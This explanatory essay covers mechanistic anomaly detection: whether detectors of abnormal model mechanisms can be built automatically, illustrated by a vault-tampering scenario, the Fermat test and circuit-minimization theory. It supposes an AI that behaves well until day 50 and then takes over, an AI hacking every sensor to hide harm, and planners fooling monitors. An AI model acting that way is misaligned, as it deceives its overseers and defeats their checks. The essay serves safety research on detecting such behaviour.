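# Can detectors of anomalous model mechanisms be constructed automatically?

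## What is the difference between a detector existing and being able to construct it?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a trained AI model produced a particular output for its usual internal reason or for a different one. Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The center is a small nonprofit for theoretical work on AI safety, which Christiano founded, and the essay describes joint work with Mark Xu, a researcher there. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting out of a model information that its outputs do not reveal.)

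Anomaly detection is an old industrial technique. Xu explained it to Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP using the example of a widget factory. Nobody there can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures each one and holds back any that lies several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this policy to a model's reasoning. An engineer has a set of cases on which the model behaved well, and wants to know when it reaches a familiar kind of output by a route that those cases did not use. The route is called the mechanism, and an input that triggers a new one is an anomaly. A detector is an efficient program, made for one particular model, that takes an input and reports whether the usual mechanism produced the output.

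A detector may exist without anyone being able to find it. Similarly, a safe has a short combination that opens it in seconds, but that doesn't help someone who has only the safe. The question is whether there is an efficient algorithm that takes any model of some class and outputs a detector for it.

### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's example has a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will record over the next hour. The setting comes from the SmartVault, a toy scenario in the earlier report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the owner chooses a security plan by entering it into the predictor and keeping it if the predicted footage still shows the diamond at the end. A plan passes if the vault's defenses stop the thief, but it also passes if somebody swaps the diamond for a fake or hangs a screen with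 a picture of it in front of the lens. Because the predictor is accurate, it outputs footage that looks the same in each case.

Adding cameras helps to detect tampering, but only up to a point. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman considers a robot arm that blocks a camera's view of the ball it is supposed to handle. A second camera at another angle defeats this trick, but a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit any loophole that remained. In an extreme case that Xu described to Filan, an AI system has hacked every camera and heartbeat sensor, and the last living human, locked in a box with access to every sensor ever made, cannot tell that everyone else is dead. Using a second model to watch the outputs has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers such a "catastrophe detector" and acknowledges that a smarter model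 could find ways to fool it.

The computation inside the predictor differs between the honest footage and the faked footage. Ordinarily the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because the cameras pick up photons reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, and a predictor with a detailed model of physics reproduces that chain of causes. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built an object that reflects light in the same way. Even if the replica were correct to the last atom, the normal explanation would not apply, according to the Alignment Research Center's essay. Atoms in a diamond usually stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap is a giant disturbance that the thief engineered to end in the original arrangement.

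In Christiano's abstract version, a function f combines the model with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond appears. On a training set free of tampering, f varies around its average E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes of the variation on the training set, and how much comes from new ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a yes-or-no version that is easier to test. A defender receives a trained network and a small trusted set of inputs on which the network behaves normally, but knows nothing about the training process or the data. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output came from the mechanisms at work on the trusted set. In both versions, it doesn't matter how strange the input looks, because a model can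 process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

All of this depends on the word "usual", whose meaning is unclear. Filan asked Xu about a model that plans to play nice until day 50 and then take over. Xu pictured the model starting every decision by checking whether the date is earlier than day 50, and turning against its operators if it is not. Training covers only the first 40 days, so the check always comes out true and the model always behaves. Any explanation of that good behavior has to include the fact that the check comes out true. On day 50 it comes out false, and a detector should raise the alarm even if nobody can see what the model is about to do. By contrast, a model that learned to add and then meets larger numbers than any in training is still adding, and should not be flagged. Filan objected that the answer depends on the level of description. Described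 abstractly enough, playing nice until a takeover becomes possible and then taking over is a single mechanism. Xu called the objection extremely valid, and Christiano acknowledges in his essay that the center did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation.

Sensor tampering may be one of the easier cases. An appendix to *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that real positives (the diamond is there) and fake positives (somebody tampered) differ in structure, and that a detector could exploit the difference. The measurements must contain more than one bit, because a single light that reads "safe" has no structure to compare. Video from one camera may have enough. The appendix describes this optimism as quite speculative.

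### Some terms from complexity theory and cryptography

The precise form of the question borrows a handful of concepts from theoretical computer science.

A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that turns an input of fixed length into an output, and its size is the number of gates. A trained neural network can be rewritten as a circuit if its weights have finite precision, so theorems about circuits apply to models too.

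An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length n of the input, such as n² or n³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, grows faster than any polynomial. For n = 300, n³ is 27 million, while 2ⁿ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

An advice string is extra information that an algorithm receives alongside its input and doesn't have to compute. In the textbook definition, the string may depend only on the input's length. Here it may depend on the model, but it must be fixed before the input arrives. If somebody could choose the advice after seeing the input, a single bit would be enough, because that bit could be the answer.

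NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a short string that lets an efficient algorithm confirm it. For example, a factor of a large number is a witness that the number is not prime, and checking it takes one division even if finding it took a long search. A witness settles only one instance, while advice has to work for every input to a model. The checking algorithm also rejects false witnesses, but there is no guarantee that bad advice can be recognized.

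A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large random primes. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

A pseudorandom function can be computed quickly by anyone who has its secret key, but without the key, no efficient test can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were chosen at random. A small circuit can therefore compute a function whose outputs appear to have no structure.

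Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a circuit while preserving what it computes. If two circuits of equal size compute the same function in different ways, and one of them is scrambled, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was. This is a problem for anyone hoping to read a mechanism off a circuit, because the scrambling hides how the original circuit computed its function.

### Benton's question

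Christiano addressed detectors directly in a second 2022 essay, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The center's "plan A" at the time was a conjecture that whenever two mechanisms inside a model are sufficiently distinct, some efficient program can tell them apart. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that a formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, which was high enough to make it a priority.

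In the discussion under the essay, Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish between mechanisms" could mean either of two things. The comment appears in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, and in substance it separates these claims:

- (1) For a model M, there is an efficient algorithm that takes an input x and outputs which mechanism M uses on x.
- (2) There is an efficient algorithm that takes the model M itself and outputs such a program for it.

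Claim (2) implies claim (1), since a program that an algorithm can output must exist. Claim (1) does not imply claim (2), and Benton argued that in practice safety work needs (2). An engineer who knows only that a detector for the vault predictor exists still doesn't know how to construct it.

The reply to this comment is unsigned on Benton's page, but its writer describes the essay's open problems in the first person as work in progress, including the search for new examples, so the reply is Christiano's. Christiano gave up the literal form of (2), which requires a construction procedure that works on every model, because he did not find it plausible for an obfuscated circuit. But he thought this failure was harmless, because a training process able to find the obfuscated circuit should be able to find the key to it just as easily. He therefore proposed a modified claim, (2′), in which the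 detector also receives an advice string that must be no harder to learn than M itself. He added that this "isn't exactly right", and nobody in the exchange gave a more precise version.

### One program, three claims

The three claims are easier to compare when a single program appears in all of them. Let D be one fixed, efficient program with three inputs: the model M, an advice string a, and the input x on which M has just produced its output. M here includes the trusted set that fixes what counts as usual. D answers "usual" or "anomalous". Assume also that for every M and x there is a correct answer, which is a large assumption while "mechanism" lacks a definition. (It does hold in experiments with backdoors, where the experimenter planted the abnormal mechanism and knows which inputs set it off.)

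- Existence, claim (1): for every model M in the class there is an advice string a, of length at most polynomial in the size of M, such that D(M, a, x) is correct for every x.
- Construction, claim (2): an efficient algorithm A computes such a string from M, so that D(M, A(M), x) is correct for every x.
- Construction at training cost, claim (2′): a search that costs about as much as training M finds such a string.

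The claim that a detector exists would be trivial without a limit on the detector's length. For any single model with n-bit inputs, a table of the correct answers for all 2ⁿ inputs could in principle serve as a detector. The claim therefore requires the detector's size to stay within a fixed polynomial of the model's size across the whole class of models.

Benton's existence claim is equivalent to the version with an advice string. If M has an efficient detector, let a be that detector's full code, and let D be a program that runs any code it is given. Conversely, hard-coding M and a into D, leaving x as the only input, gives an efficient detector for M.

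Suppose some efficient program D(M, x) gives correct answers without advice. Then constructing a detector for a given model M is trivial. The construction procedure prints the program "on input x, run D(M, x)" with the weights of M pasted in, which takes about as long as copying the weights and requires no search or learning. Conversely, if an efficient algorithm A computes the advice from the model, then D(M, A(M), x) is an efficient program that needs only M and x. So the construction claim (2) is true exactly when one advice-free detector works for the whole class of models.

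A detector can therefore exist even when we can't construct it efficiently, but only if detection becomes easy given some information that is specific to each model and short enough to write down, and no efficient algorithm can extract that information from the model's weights.

One of Christiano's toy problems shows what that information might be. In the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die by simple rules, a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally, one cell every four steps. Christiano imagines a grid of 100 by 100 cells with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), and a model that predicts when each sensor will see a live cell. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a single glider crossed from one to the other. The anomaly is a pair of unrelated gliders that hit the two sensors with the same timing. To learn the dynamics,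 the model would probably have to train on the state of the whole grid as well, in an encoding that humans cannot read. Suppose it did, and its activations now track the grid in that encoding. A useful advice string would then be the key to the encoding, or just the part that covers the cells near (50, 50). D would run the model, decode those cells for the moment 100 steps after the first sensor fired, and check for a glider crossing. This takes a few lines of code with the key, but without it somebody first has to work out the encoding from the weights.

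Trying candidate advice strings one after another does not work in general, even when the advice is short. Sixty bits of advice already allow about 10¹⁸ candidates. A worse problem is knowing when to stop, because the trusted set contains only normal cases, and a worthless detector that labels everything "usual" classifies all of them correctly. Ruling out that detector would require examples of anomalies, and nobody has any for the tampering that matters most.

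Several existing methods are already advice-free. Keenan and colleagues, for instance, repeatedly make small changes to a network's weights and measure whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. A weak correlation counts as evidence of an anomaly. The same procedure applies to any differentiable network with a trusted set, so building a detector for a new network takes no ingenuity. But the construction claim also requires a guarantee that the detector's answers are correct for every network in a broad class, and these methods don't provide one.

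Claim (2′) changes both the budget and the information available to the search. The algorithm A in the construction claim (2) has only the finished weights, whereas a search that runs during training can also use the data, the random seeds and every intermediate version of the weights. Information that is easy to record during training may be hard to recover afterwards. Keenan and colleagues' defender receives a network from a stranger and so needs (2), but (2′) could be enough for a company that trains its own model.

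Christiano measured advice in two ways, by how hard it is to learn and by how long it is. The reply to Benton requires that the advice be no harder to learn than M. In another comment, Christiano asked for a program that takes a model, an explanation of its mechanism and an advice string, and returns a detector, with the advice shorter than the model and the explanation together. A string that a search can find in few steps can't be very long, since writing down each bit takes at least one step, but a short string can still take a huge number of steps to find. For example, a 256-bit cryptographic key is far shorter than any modern model, but guessing it could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A short advice string is therefore weaker evidence for (2′) than it may seem.

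An efficient algorithm that works from the finished weights can always run at the end of training, so (2) implies (2′) if "about the cost" allows a polynomial factor. In turn, (2′) implies (1), because a detector must exist for a search to find it.

### What fails without an efficient detector

If (1) is false, the usual remedies fail too, so the claim matters in practice even though it is the weakest one and does not provide a detector.

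The simplest remedy is to train on labels. An infallible witness could watch the vault and mark each of a billion inputs "diamond safe" or "camera tampered with", and an engineer could train a second network on these labels to recognize tampering from the predictor's internals. Training selects one program from a family of efficient programs, the networks of a given size. If every program in that family is wrong about a large share of the cases, the selected one will be too, even with a billion more labels. The Alignment Research Center's essay makes the same point about rewarding a model for honest answers, which does not help if no efficient program can give those answers, however low their loss would be.

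If (1) fails, every efficient program errs on at least one input, but an efficient detector might still err only very rarely. That would be good enough for many applications. Here, however, a planner searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions, and this search can select exactly the rare cases that the detector gets wrong. The center therefore looks for guarantees that cover the worst case.

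Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, has the same problem. However well researchers understand the vault predictor in general, they still need a procedure that decides whether a particular prediction rests on tampering, and by assumption every such procedure takes too long. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has the problem too if the best available planner relies on a model whose mechanisms nobody can tell apart. Christiano thought that debate might at least fail less badly in that case, by producing systems that cannot compete with less careful ones. The remaining options use some feature of tampering other than its being a distinct mechanism. One is to make the sensors so secure that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond.

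Benton and Christiano both doubted that (1) holds for every conceivable model. Benton nevertheless thought that it has to hold for sensor tampering if anyone is to have a chance of aligning a system capable of it, and hoped that tampering has special features that would also make a detector possible to construct. Christiano worked on (1) because its difficulty seemed to be the main reason for thinking (2′) impossible, and because understanding why detectors always exist, if they do, would probably give hints about how to build them. If they do not always exist, Christiano expected that somebody should be able to find a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell which one was at work. In 2022 Christiano had no such example. The nearest candidate was the Fermat test, a fast check for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass, but an efficient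 detector turned out to exist for that case.

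## Is there a case where a detector exists but no automatic route to it is known?

The Fermat test for prime numbers is Christiano's closest candidate for a pair of indistinguishable mechanisms. It has an efficient detector, and mathematicians understand exactly why that detector works, but nobody knows how an algorithm could have derived the detector from the Fermat test.

The test takes a number n, picks a random whole number a smaller than n, and outputs "pass" if aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, written aⁿ ≡ a (mod n). Repeated squaring makes this fast even when n has hundreds of digits. By Fermat's little theorem, every prime passes for every a. Most composite numbers fail for some a. For example, 341 = 11 · 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, which gives the remainder 168. If n fails for any a that shares no factor with it, it fails for at least half of all such values,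 so a few random tries are usually enough. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every a.

In Christiano's analogy, a pass corresponds to a prediction that the sensors will show smiling human faces, a prime to people who really are happy, and a Carmichael number to tampering with the sensors. Given a number that passes, the detector must report whether it is prime.

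Some pairs of mechanisms are easy to separate. If a circuit outputs 1 whenever either of two smaller circuits, A or B, outputs 1, running A and B separately shows which one was responsible. The Fermat test has no such parts, since it uses the same chain of multiplications for primes and Carmichael numbers.

### Why 561 passes

The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17. Fermat's theorem implies that a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p) for any prime p and any a that is not a multiple of p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and each of these divides 560:

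- 560 = 2 · 280
- 560 = 10 · 56
- 560 = 16 · 35

So for each of the primes 3, 11 and 17, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime, unless a is a multiple of it. Either way, a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of all three primes, and therefore of 561.

By Korselt's criterion, a composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2024) uses this criterion to search for new examples. A prime meets both conditions trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number has several smaller prime factors and meets the conditions through a set of coincidences. Christiano counts these as two mechanisms, though Filan's objection about levels of description applies here too, since the same conditions cover both cases. Christiano acknowledged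 that the two might not be distinct. One of his aims after the essay was to look for a precise sense in which primes and Carmichael numbers are not really distinct mechanisms while sensor tampering would be.

A random sample is unlikely to contain a Carmichael number. There are 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. A random sample of a thousand numbers below a million that always pass would contain no Carmichael numbers more than half the time. They become rarer as numbers grow. Shallue and Webster counted 49,679,870 below 10²², or about one for every four trillion primes.

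But a search can easily find Carmichael numbers. If someone searches for a large prime with some additional property, using the Fermat test as the definition of "prime", and the property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, the property is being a multiple of 17 larger than 17. No prime has this property, and a search that starts at the bottom and tries several values of a for each number will almost certainly stop at the Carmichael number 561. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* applies the same reasoning to actions. If keeping people safe becomes harder over time, actions that only look safe will eventually outnumber actions that are safe, and a search for actions with good-looking predictions will mostly find ones that only look safe.

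### Two tests that separate the cases

The best-known remedy is the Miller–Rabin test. Gary Miller published a test in 1975, and Michael Rabin soon turned it into a randomized algorithm (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004, *PRIMES is in P*). The Miller–Rabin test also uses the fact that the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1. If p is prime and x² ≡ 1 (mod p), then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). Because p is prime, it must divide one of these factors, so x ≡ 1 or −1 (mod p). Modulo a composite number, 1 can have other square roots.

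To apply this to 561, halve 560 until the result is odd, which gives 35 after four steps. Then compute 2³⁵ modulo 561 and keep squaring:

| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The Fermat test uses only the last entry, which is what a prime would give. The 67 shows that 561 is not prime. Its square is 4489 = 8 · 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, and if 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and 560 (the same as −1). Of the 560 possible starting values, only 10 fail to show that 561 is composite.

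The 67 also gives factors of 561. Since 66 · 68 is a multiple of 561 and neither 66 nor 68 is, each must share a factor with 561, and the largest common factors are 33 and 17. *Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (Computational Complexity, 2025), a blog post about this side effect, includes a worked example in which the base 29 also leads to 67. Any base that shows a Carmichael number is composite also yields one of its factors.

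The usual Fermat test may already compute the decisive value, 67. A common way of computing 2⁵⁶⁰ processes the binary digits of the exponent from left to right, computing 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ on the way. In a model that worked like this, 67 would appear among the activations, and a detector would only have to compare it with 1 and −1. The hard part is working out which intermediate values matter and what a prime would have produced there.

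Christiano's other example, the randomized AKS test, bears the initials of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena. It replaces the number a in Fermat's theorem with the expression X + a, where X is an unknown. If a and n have no common factor, then

(X + a)ⁿ ≡ Xⁿ + a (mod n)

holds, coefficient by coefficient, exactly when n is prime. Expanding (X + 1)⁵, for instance, gives the middle coefficients 5, 10, 10 and 5, all multiples of 5. Expanding (X + 1)⁴ gives 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4.

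A large n gives too many coefficients to write out, so the test sets Xʳ = 1 for some small number r. This reduces every polynomial to r coefficients and makes repeated squaring practical again. Take n = 561, r = 5 and a = 1. Because 561 is one more than a multiple of 5, X⁵⁶¹ becomes X, so a prime would give (X + 1)⁵⁶¹ ≡ X + 1. The result is instead 67 + 67X + 528X² + 495X³ + 528X⁴, so 561 fails the test. For a composite n, a randomly chosen a produces such a mismatch with high probability. Agrawal and colleagues later removed the randomness by proving that, for a suitable r and after a few simple checks, testing a short list of values of a is enough to determine whether n is prime.

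The unknown X is essential. *Lecture 14* (Kopparty and Fox, 2014) considers a more natural shortcut, which is to replace X with a random number x and compare the two sides. If n is a Carmichael number, (x + 1)ⁿ and xⁿ + 1 both leave the remainder x + 1 when divided by n, so the shortcut is the Fermat test again, with the same exceptions. Using a random polynomial does work. Agrawal's *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Testing Primality* describes a version that divides both sides by a random polynomial of degree about log n and compares the remainders.

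### From the weak test to a strong one

Taken literally, the construction claim (2) is trivial for a single model. If the class contains only the Fermat test, a procedure can satisfy the claim by ignoring its input and printing the Miller–Rabin test. Christiano wanted a general procedure that would also work on models unrelated to numbers. ARC's essay describes the goal as finding out whether one can "mechanically turn a test for probable primes into a probabilistic test for primes".

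Neither of the stronger tests obviously follows from the Fermat test. Miller–Rabin needs the fact about square roots of 1, and AKS needs the fact about coefficients. Neither fact appears in the Fermat test's code, which consists of multiplications and a comparison. The stronger tests are also somewhat longer. A training process might therefore find the Fermat test but need far more time to find either of the others. If so, the low-compute search in claim (2′) would fail.

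Christiano suggested describing the stronger test by how it differs from the weaker one. The description might consist of pointers to parts of the Fermat test and the instruction "randomize these parts". If the pointers took fewer parameters to specify than the Fermat test, a search that could find that test should be able to find the pointers too. Christiano knew of no such scheme but thought one was plausible, particularly for AKS.

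It is unclear what the pointers would have to select. The number a is already random, and Kopparty and Fox's failed shortcut shows that replacing it with another random number changes nothing. For AKS, the pointers would have to select the routine that multiplies two numbers modulo n, and the instruction would have to replace it with one that multiplies polynomials. This is a change in only one place, but the general procedure would then need to have polynomials available, and a skeptic could object that somebody had put them there with the answer in mind.

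A statistical search might make some progress toward the Miller–Rabin test. In the version of the Fermat test that passes through 2³⁵ and 2⁷⁰, if n is prime, any value whose square gives 1 is itself 1 or −1. A program that recorded the intermediate results for thousands of primes could find that this pattern has no exceptions, and raise an alarm when 561 breaks it. But it would also find many other patterns. For example, large primes are never multiples of 3, and an alarm based on that would also catch 561 but would miss every Carmichael number without small factors. With no known anomalies to test the alarms on, the program could not tell a reliable pattern from an inadequate one.

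A successful method would rediscover a piece of number theory without starting from any facts about numbers. In 1885 the Czech mathematician Václav Šimerka found the first seven Carmichael numbers, the anomalies in this case, about ninety years before Miller and Rabin developed an efficient detector. That gap slightly exaggerates the difficulty, because few people needed a fast test before there were computers. Christiano called an automatic method "a tall order". He focused on primes because the case looked the most hopeless, and said that solving it would make him meaningfully more optimistic about distinguishing mechanisms in general. A short description would still not be conclusive, because gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn, might find the Fermat test easily and get stuck on the way to the better one.

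Nobody appears to have published such a method since. Language models can write out the Miller–Rabin test, but when Computational Complexity published its post in November 2025, none of the AI models its author had tried identified the test as a way to factor Carmichael numbers. Google's Gemini 3, released after the post was written, did produce the factoring algorithm, although a reader suspected that it had looked up the answer online. Gemini 3 was trained on a great deal of number theory, so its success is weak evidence about what a procedure could do without any.

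### Reasons for the 20% estimate

The primality example is also part of why Christiano gave the center's conjecture about distinct mechanisms only about a 20% chance. Even where a detector exists, as it does for primes, it is easy to imagine finding the mechanism and never finding the detector. The other reason was that the conjecture covers every circuit, so it has consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks at once, and Christiano had never seen a statement like it.

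The first reason concerns whether detectors always exist, and the second concerns whether anyone can find them. On the question of existence, the primes support the conjecture, because they looked like a hard case but turned out to have a good detector.

Christiano saw some further evidence in its favor, since it would be strange for a hidden structure inside a circuit to affect the output without being detectable. But in some mathematical circuits, such as the Fermat test, a structure affects the output without ever appearing explicitly. Dividing 29¹⁴³ by 143 leaves a remainder of 35 instead of 29, which proves that 143 has smaller factors but does not show that they are 11 and 13.

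Another example is the determinant, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. Suppose n workers apply for n jobs and each is qualified for some of them. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job they are qualified for. Consider a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number wherever the worker is qualified for the job and 0 everywhere else. Its determinant is a sum of terms, each with a plus or minus sign, one for every way of assigning the workers to different jobs. Each term is the product of the n entries that the assignment selects, so it is zero if any worker is unqualified for the assigned job. A nonzero determinant therefore proves that a perfect matching exists. If one does exist, the terms are very unlikely to cancel to exactly zero.

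Twenty workers can fill twenty jobs in about 2.4 · 10¹⁸ ways, but the standard method computes the determinant in a few thousand steps without producing a matching. We can easily extract one afterwards by setting each entry to 0 in turn and recomputing the determinant. If the determinant is still nonzero, we leave the entry at 0; otherwise we restore it. The nonzero entries left at the end form a perfect matching. So the determinant weakens the intuition that a hidden structure must appear in the computation, but it is not a counterexample to the conjecture.

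In every case Christiano knew of, there was an efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart. Christiano gave this limited weight, partly because counterexamples are hard to find in general and partly because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition. Without a definition, mathematicians have little to work on, and a defender of the conjecture can always change what counts as distinct to exclude an apparent counterexample.

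### The capability objection

In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's essay, Thane Ruthenis objected that the Fermat test illustrates a lack of capability and has little to do with alignment. Ruthenis compared training a model on numbers that happen to include no Carmichael numbers to training a predictor on data without a certain kind of tampering. His example was "etheric interference", an imagined unknown force that makes the sensors give false readings and never leaves a discrepancy in the data. He argued that no model could learn to recognize it, and that the usual remedy would apply, which is to catch a case and add it to the training set. He added that an AI system doing the tampering itself could hardly use a method it doesn't know about.

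Christiano replied that a system can find a Carmichael number without recognizing it as one, by running the Fermat test on one candidate after another until one passes. Similarly, a planner can go through actions until the predicted outcome looks good. Etheric interference did not worry Christiano, because a predictor that cannot foresee its effects gives the planner no reason to choose actions that exploit it. The worrying cases are those in which the predictor foresees successful tampering by applying the same laws it learned from ordinary data. Likewise, the Fermat test makes no arithmetic mistake on 561, which does satisfy a⁵⁶¹ ≡ a.

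The reply also implies that additional data is of limited use. Anyone can produce a clean set of labeled numbers, but that doesn't solve the problem of getting from the Fermat test to a stronger test automatically.

Ruthenis accepted that a search could exploit such a gap but doubted that a realistic predictor would have one. He argued that a predictor that simulates the world step by step represents the causes of what the cameras record, and those causes differ when somebody has tampered with the cameras. A predictor that hid this difference would have to work much more strangely than a physics simulation. Christiano agreed that such a model would be bizarre and that it should be possible to settle whether one can exist. He called the primes his "single lame example" and said it felt extremely unlike sensor tampering. The essay suggests this may be because whether a number is prime is something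 like a raw fact, with little internal structure, while a capable predictor may have some mechanical understanding of the systems whose behavior it predicts. If this kind of understanding ruled out cases like the Fermat test, engineers could monitor their models for that understanding, but Christiano offered the idea only as a vague illustration.

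## When does the existence of a small circuit mean that one can be found?

The Fermat test is a single case, but meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine the complexity of a given function, has general theorems about when an efficient algorithm can find a small circuit for a function that has one. These theorems are not about detectors for AI models, so any lesson for detectors is an inference.

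### Deciding and finding

The field's central question is the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP). Given a function's full table of values and a number s, does some circuit of at most s gates compute the function? For example, the majority function of three bits outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1. Its table is 00010111, with the inputs listed from 000 to 111. For s = 4 the answer is yes, because (x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y)) computes the function with four gates.

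A function of n bits has a table with N = 2ⁿ entries, and an algorithm is "efficient" in this setting if it runs in time polynomial in N. A proposed circuit can therefore be checked efficiently by counting its gates, running it on all 2ⁿ inputs and comparing the results with the table. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) uses this check to show that MCSP is in NP, with the circuit as the witness. Theorists have neither found an efficient algorithm for MCSP nor proved that it is NP-complete, which would mean that every other NP problem can be efficiently translated into it. Soviet mathematicians were already asking in the 1950s, before the theory of NP existed, whether such problems require *perebor*, or brute-force search. According to *Connecting Perebor Conjectures* (Ilango, 2020), Leonid Levin delayed publishing his first results on NP-completeness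 because he hoped to include MCSP.

An algorithm for MCSP only has to answer yes or no, while an algorithm for its search version has to output the smallest circuit. Anyone who can find that circuit can also solve MCSP by counting the circuit's gates. Whether the reverse holds has been open since at least 1999. No one has ruled out that MCSP has a linear-time algorithm while finding the circuit takes exponential time, a possibility that Ilango calls "a bit unnerving".

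For satisfiability (SAT), the best-known problem in NP, finding is no harder than deciding. The problem is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND (NOT y OR NOT z)

and suppose that a black box answers yes or no for any formula we give it. It answers yes for this one. Now set x to true and ask again about what remains, which is z AND (NOT y OR NOT z). The answer is still yes, so x can stay true. Setting y to true as well leaves z AND NOT z, and the answer is no, so y must be false. One more question settles that z is true. A formula with a thousand variables takes about a thousand questions, though it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments.

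This works because a formula with one variable filled in is still a formula. Circuits have no such property. Checking a guess for the first gate means finding out whether a circuit of at most s gates starts with it, but MCSP accepts only a table and a number, and there is no obvious way to express the guess as a new table. Quantum circuits are easier to handle because every quantum gate can be undone, unlike an AND gate, which loses information. *Quantum Meets the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2021) uses this to find a circuit one gate at a time. The procedure tries each possible last gate, undoes it, and checks whether the remaining operation needs one gate fewer. If so, the guess was right and the procedure moves on to the next gate.

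If MCSP were NP-complete, finding a small circuit would reduce to deciding whether one exists. An algorithm could translate the question about the first gate into a SAT formula, then translate that formula into an ordinary MCSP question. Proving MCSP NP-complete would therefore require showing that such a reduction exists, which nobody has done.

### Partial results for formulas

Ilango made progress on formulas, which are circuits that use the output of each gate only once. A formula's size is the number of times variables occur in it. Ilango's method builds an optimal formula for a function f from the top down. If the top gate is an AND, it joins optimal formulas for two functions g and h such that f = g AND h. The difficulty is finding g and h among an astronomical number of functions.

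The method uses a second function, which has an extra input z and equals f when z = 0 and g when z = 1. If g is half of an optimal formula g AND h for f, this second function can be computed by g AND (h OR z), which has only one more variable occurrence than f needs. An oracle for formula size, an imaginary black box that gives a function's minimum formula size in one step, can therefore screen candidates for g. It is then easy to check a pair of surviving candidates, g and h, because g AND h must equal f and their minimum sizes must add up to that of f.

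The running time is O(N⁶t²), where t is the number of optimal or nearly optimal formulas for f. Nobody has a good bound on t. In the worst case, a variant of the method takes time 2^(0.67N), compared with about 2^N for brute force. For a function of ten bits, N is 1,024, so the exponent falls from 1,024 to about 686. This is a theoretical advance, but finding may still take far longer than deciding.

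Estimating the size of the smallest circuit and finding a small circuit are much more closely connected when approximate answers are allowed. Ilango cites a 2018 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that if an efficient randomized algorithm can estimate minimum circuit size, even quite roughly, then another can produce a correct circuit whose size is within a similar factor of the minimum. The second algorithm puts a copy of the first in the circuit it produces, so it needs the first algorithm's code, and black-box access doesn't seem to be enough.

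Some evidence that formula minimization is hard no longer counts, because it depends on a hypothesis that has been refuted. *The Minimum Formula Size Problem is (ETH) Hard* (Ilango, 2021) assumed the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which held that SAT with three variables per clause takes time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that ETH is false. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), the new algorithm's running time has an exponent of order n log log n/√(log n), slightly less than linear in n. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) also depends on ETH. Both papers' conclusions may still be true. An older argument that formula minimization is hard, because an efficient algorithm for it would break certain pseudorandom functions, does not depend on ETH.

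It still seems to be an open question, even after this year's many AI results, whether finding a small circuit reduces to deciding whether one exists (MCSP). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from early October, has 40 groups of theorems in theoretical computer science by an unreleased OpenAI model, and none of the titles mentions circuit minimization.

### How to find a circuit for SAT

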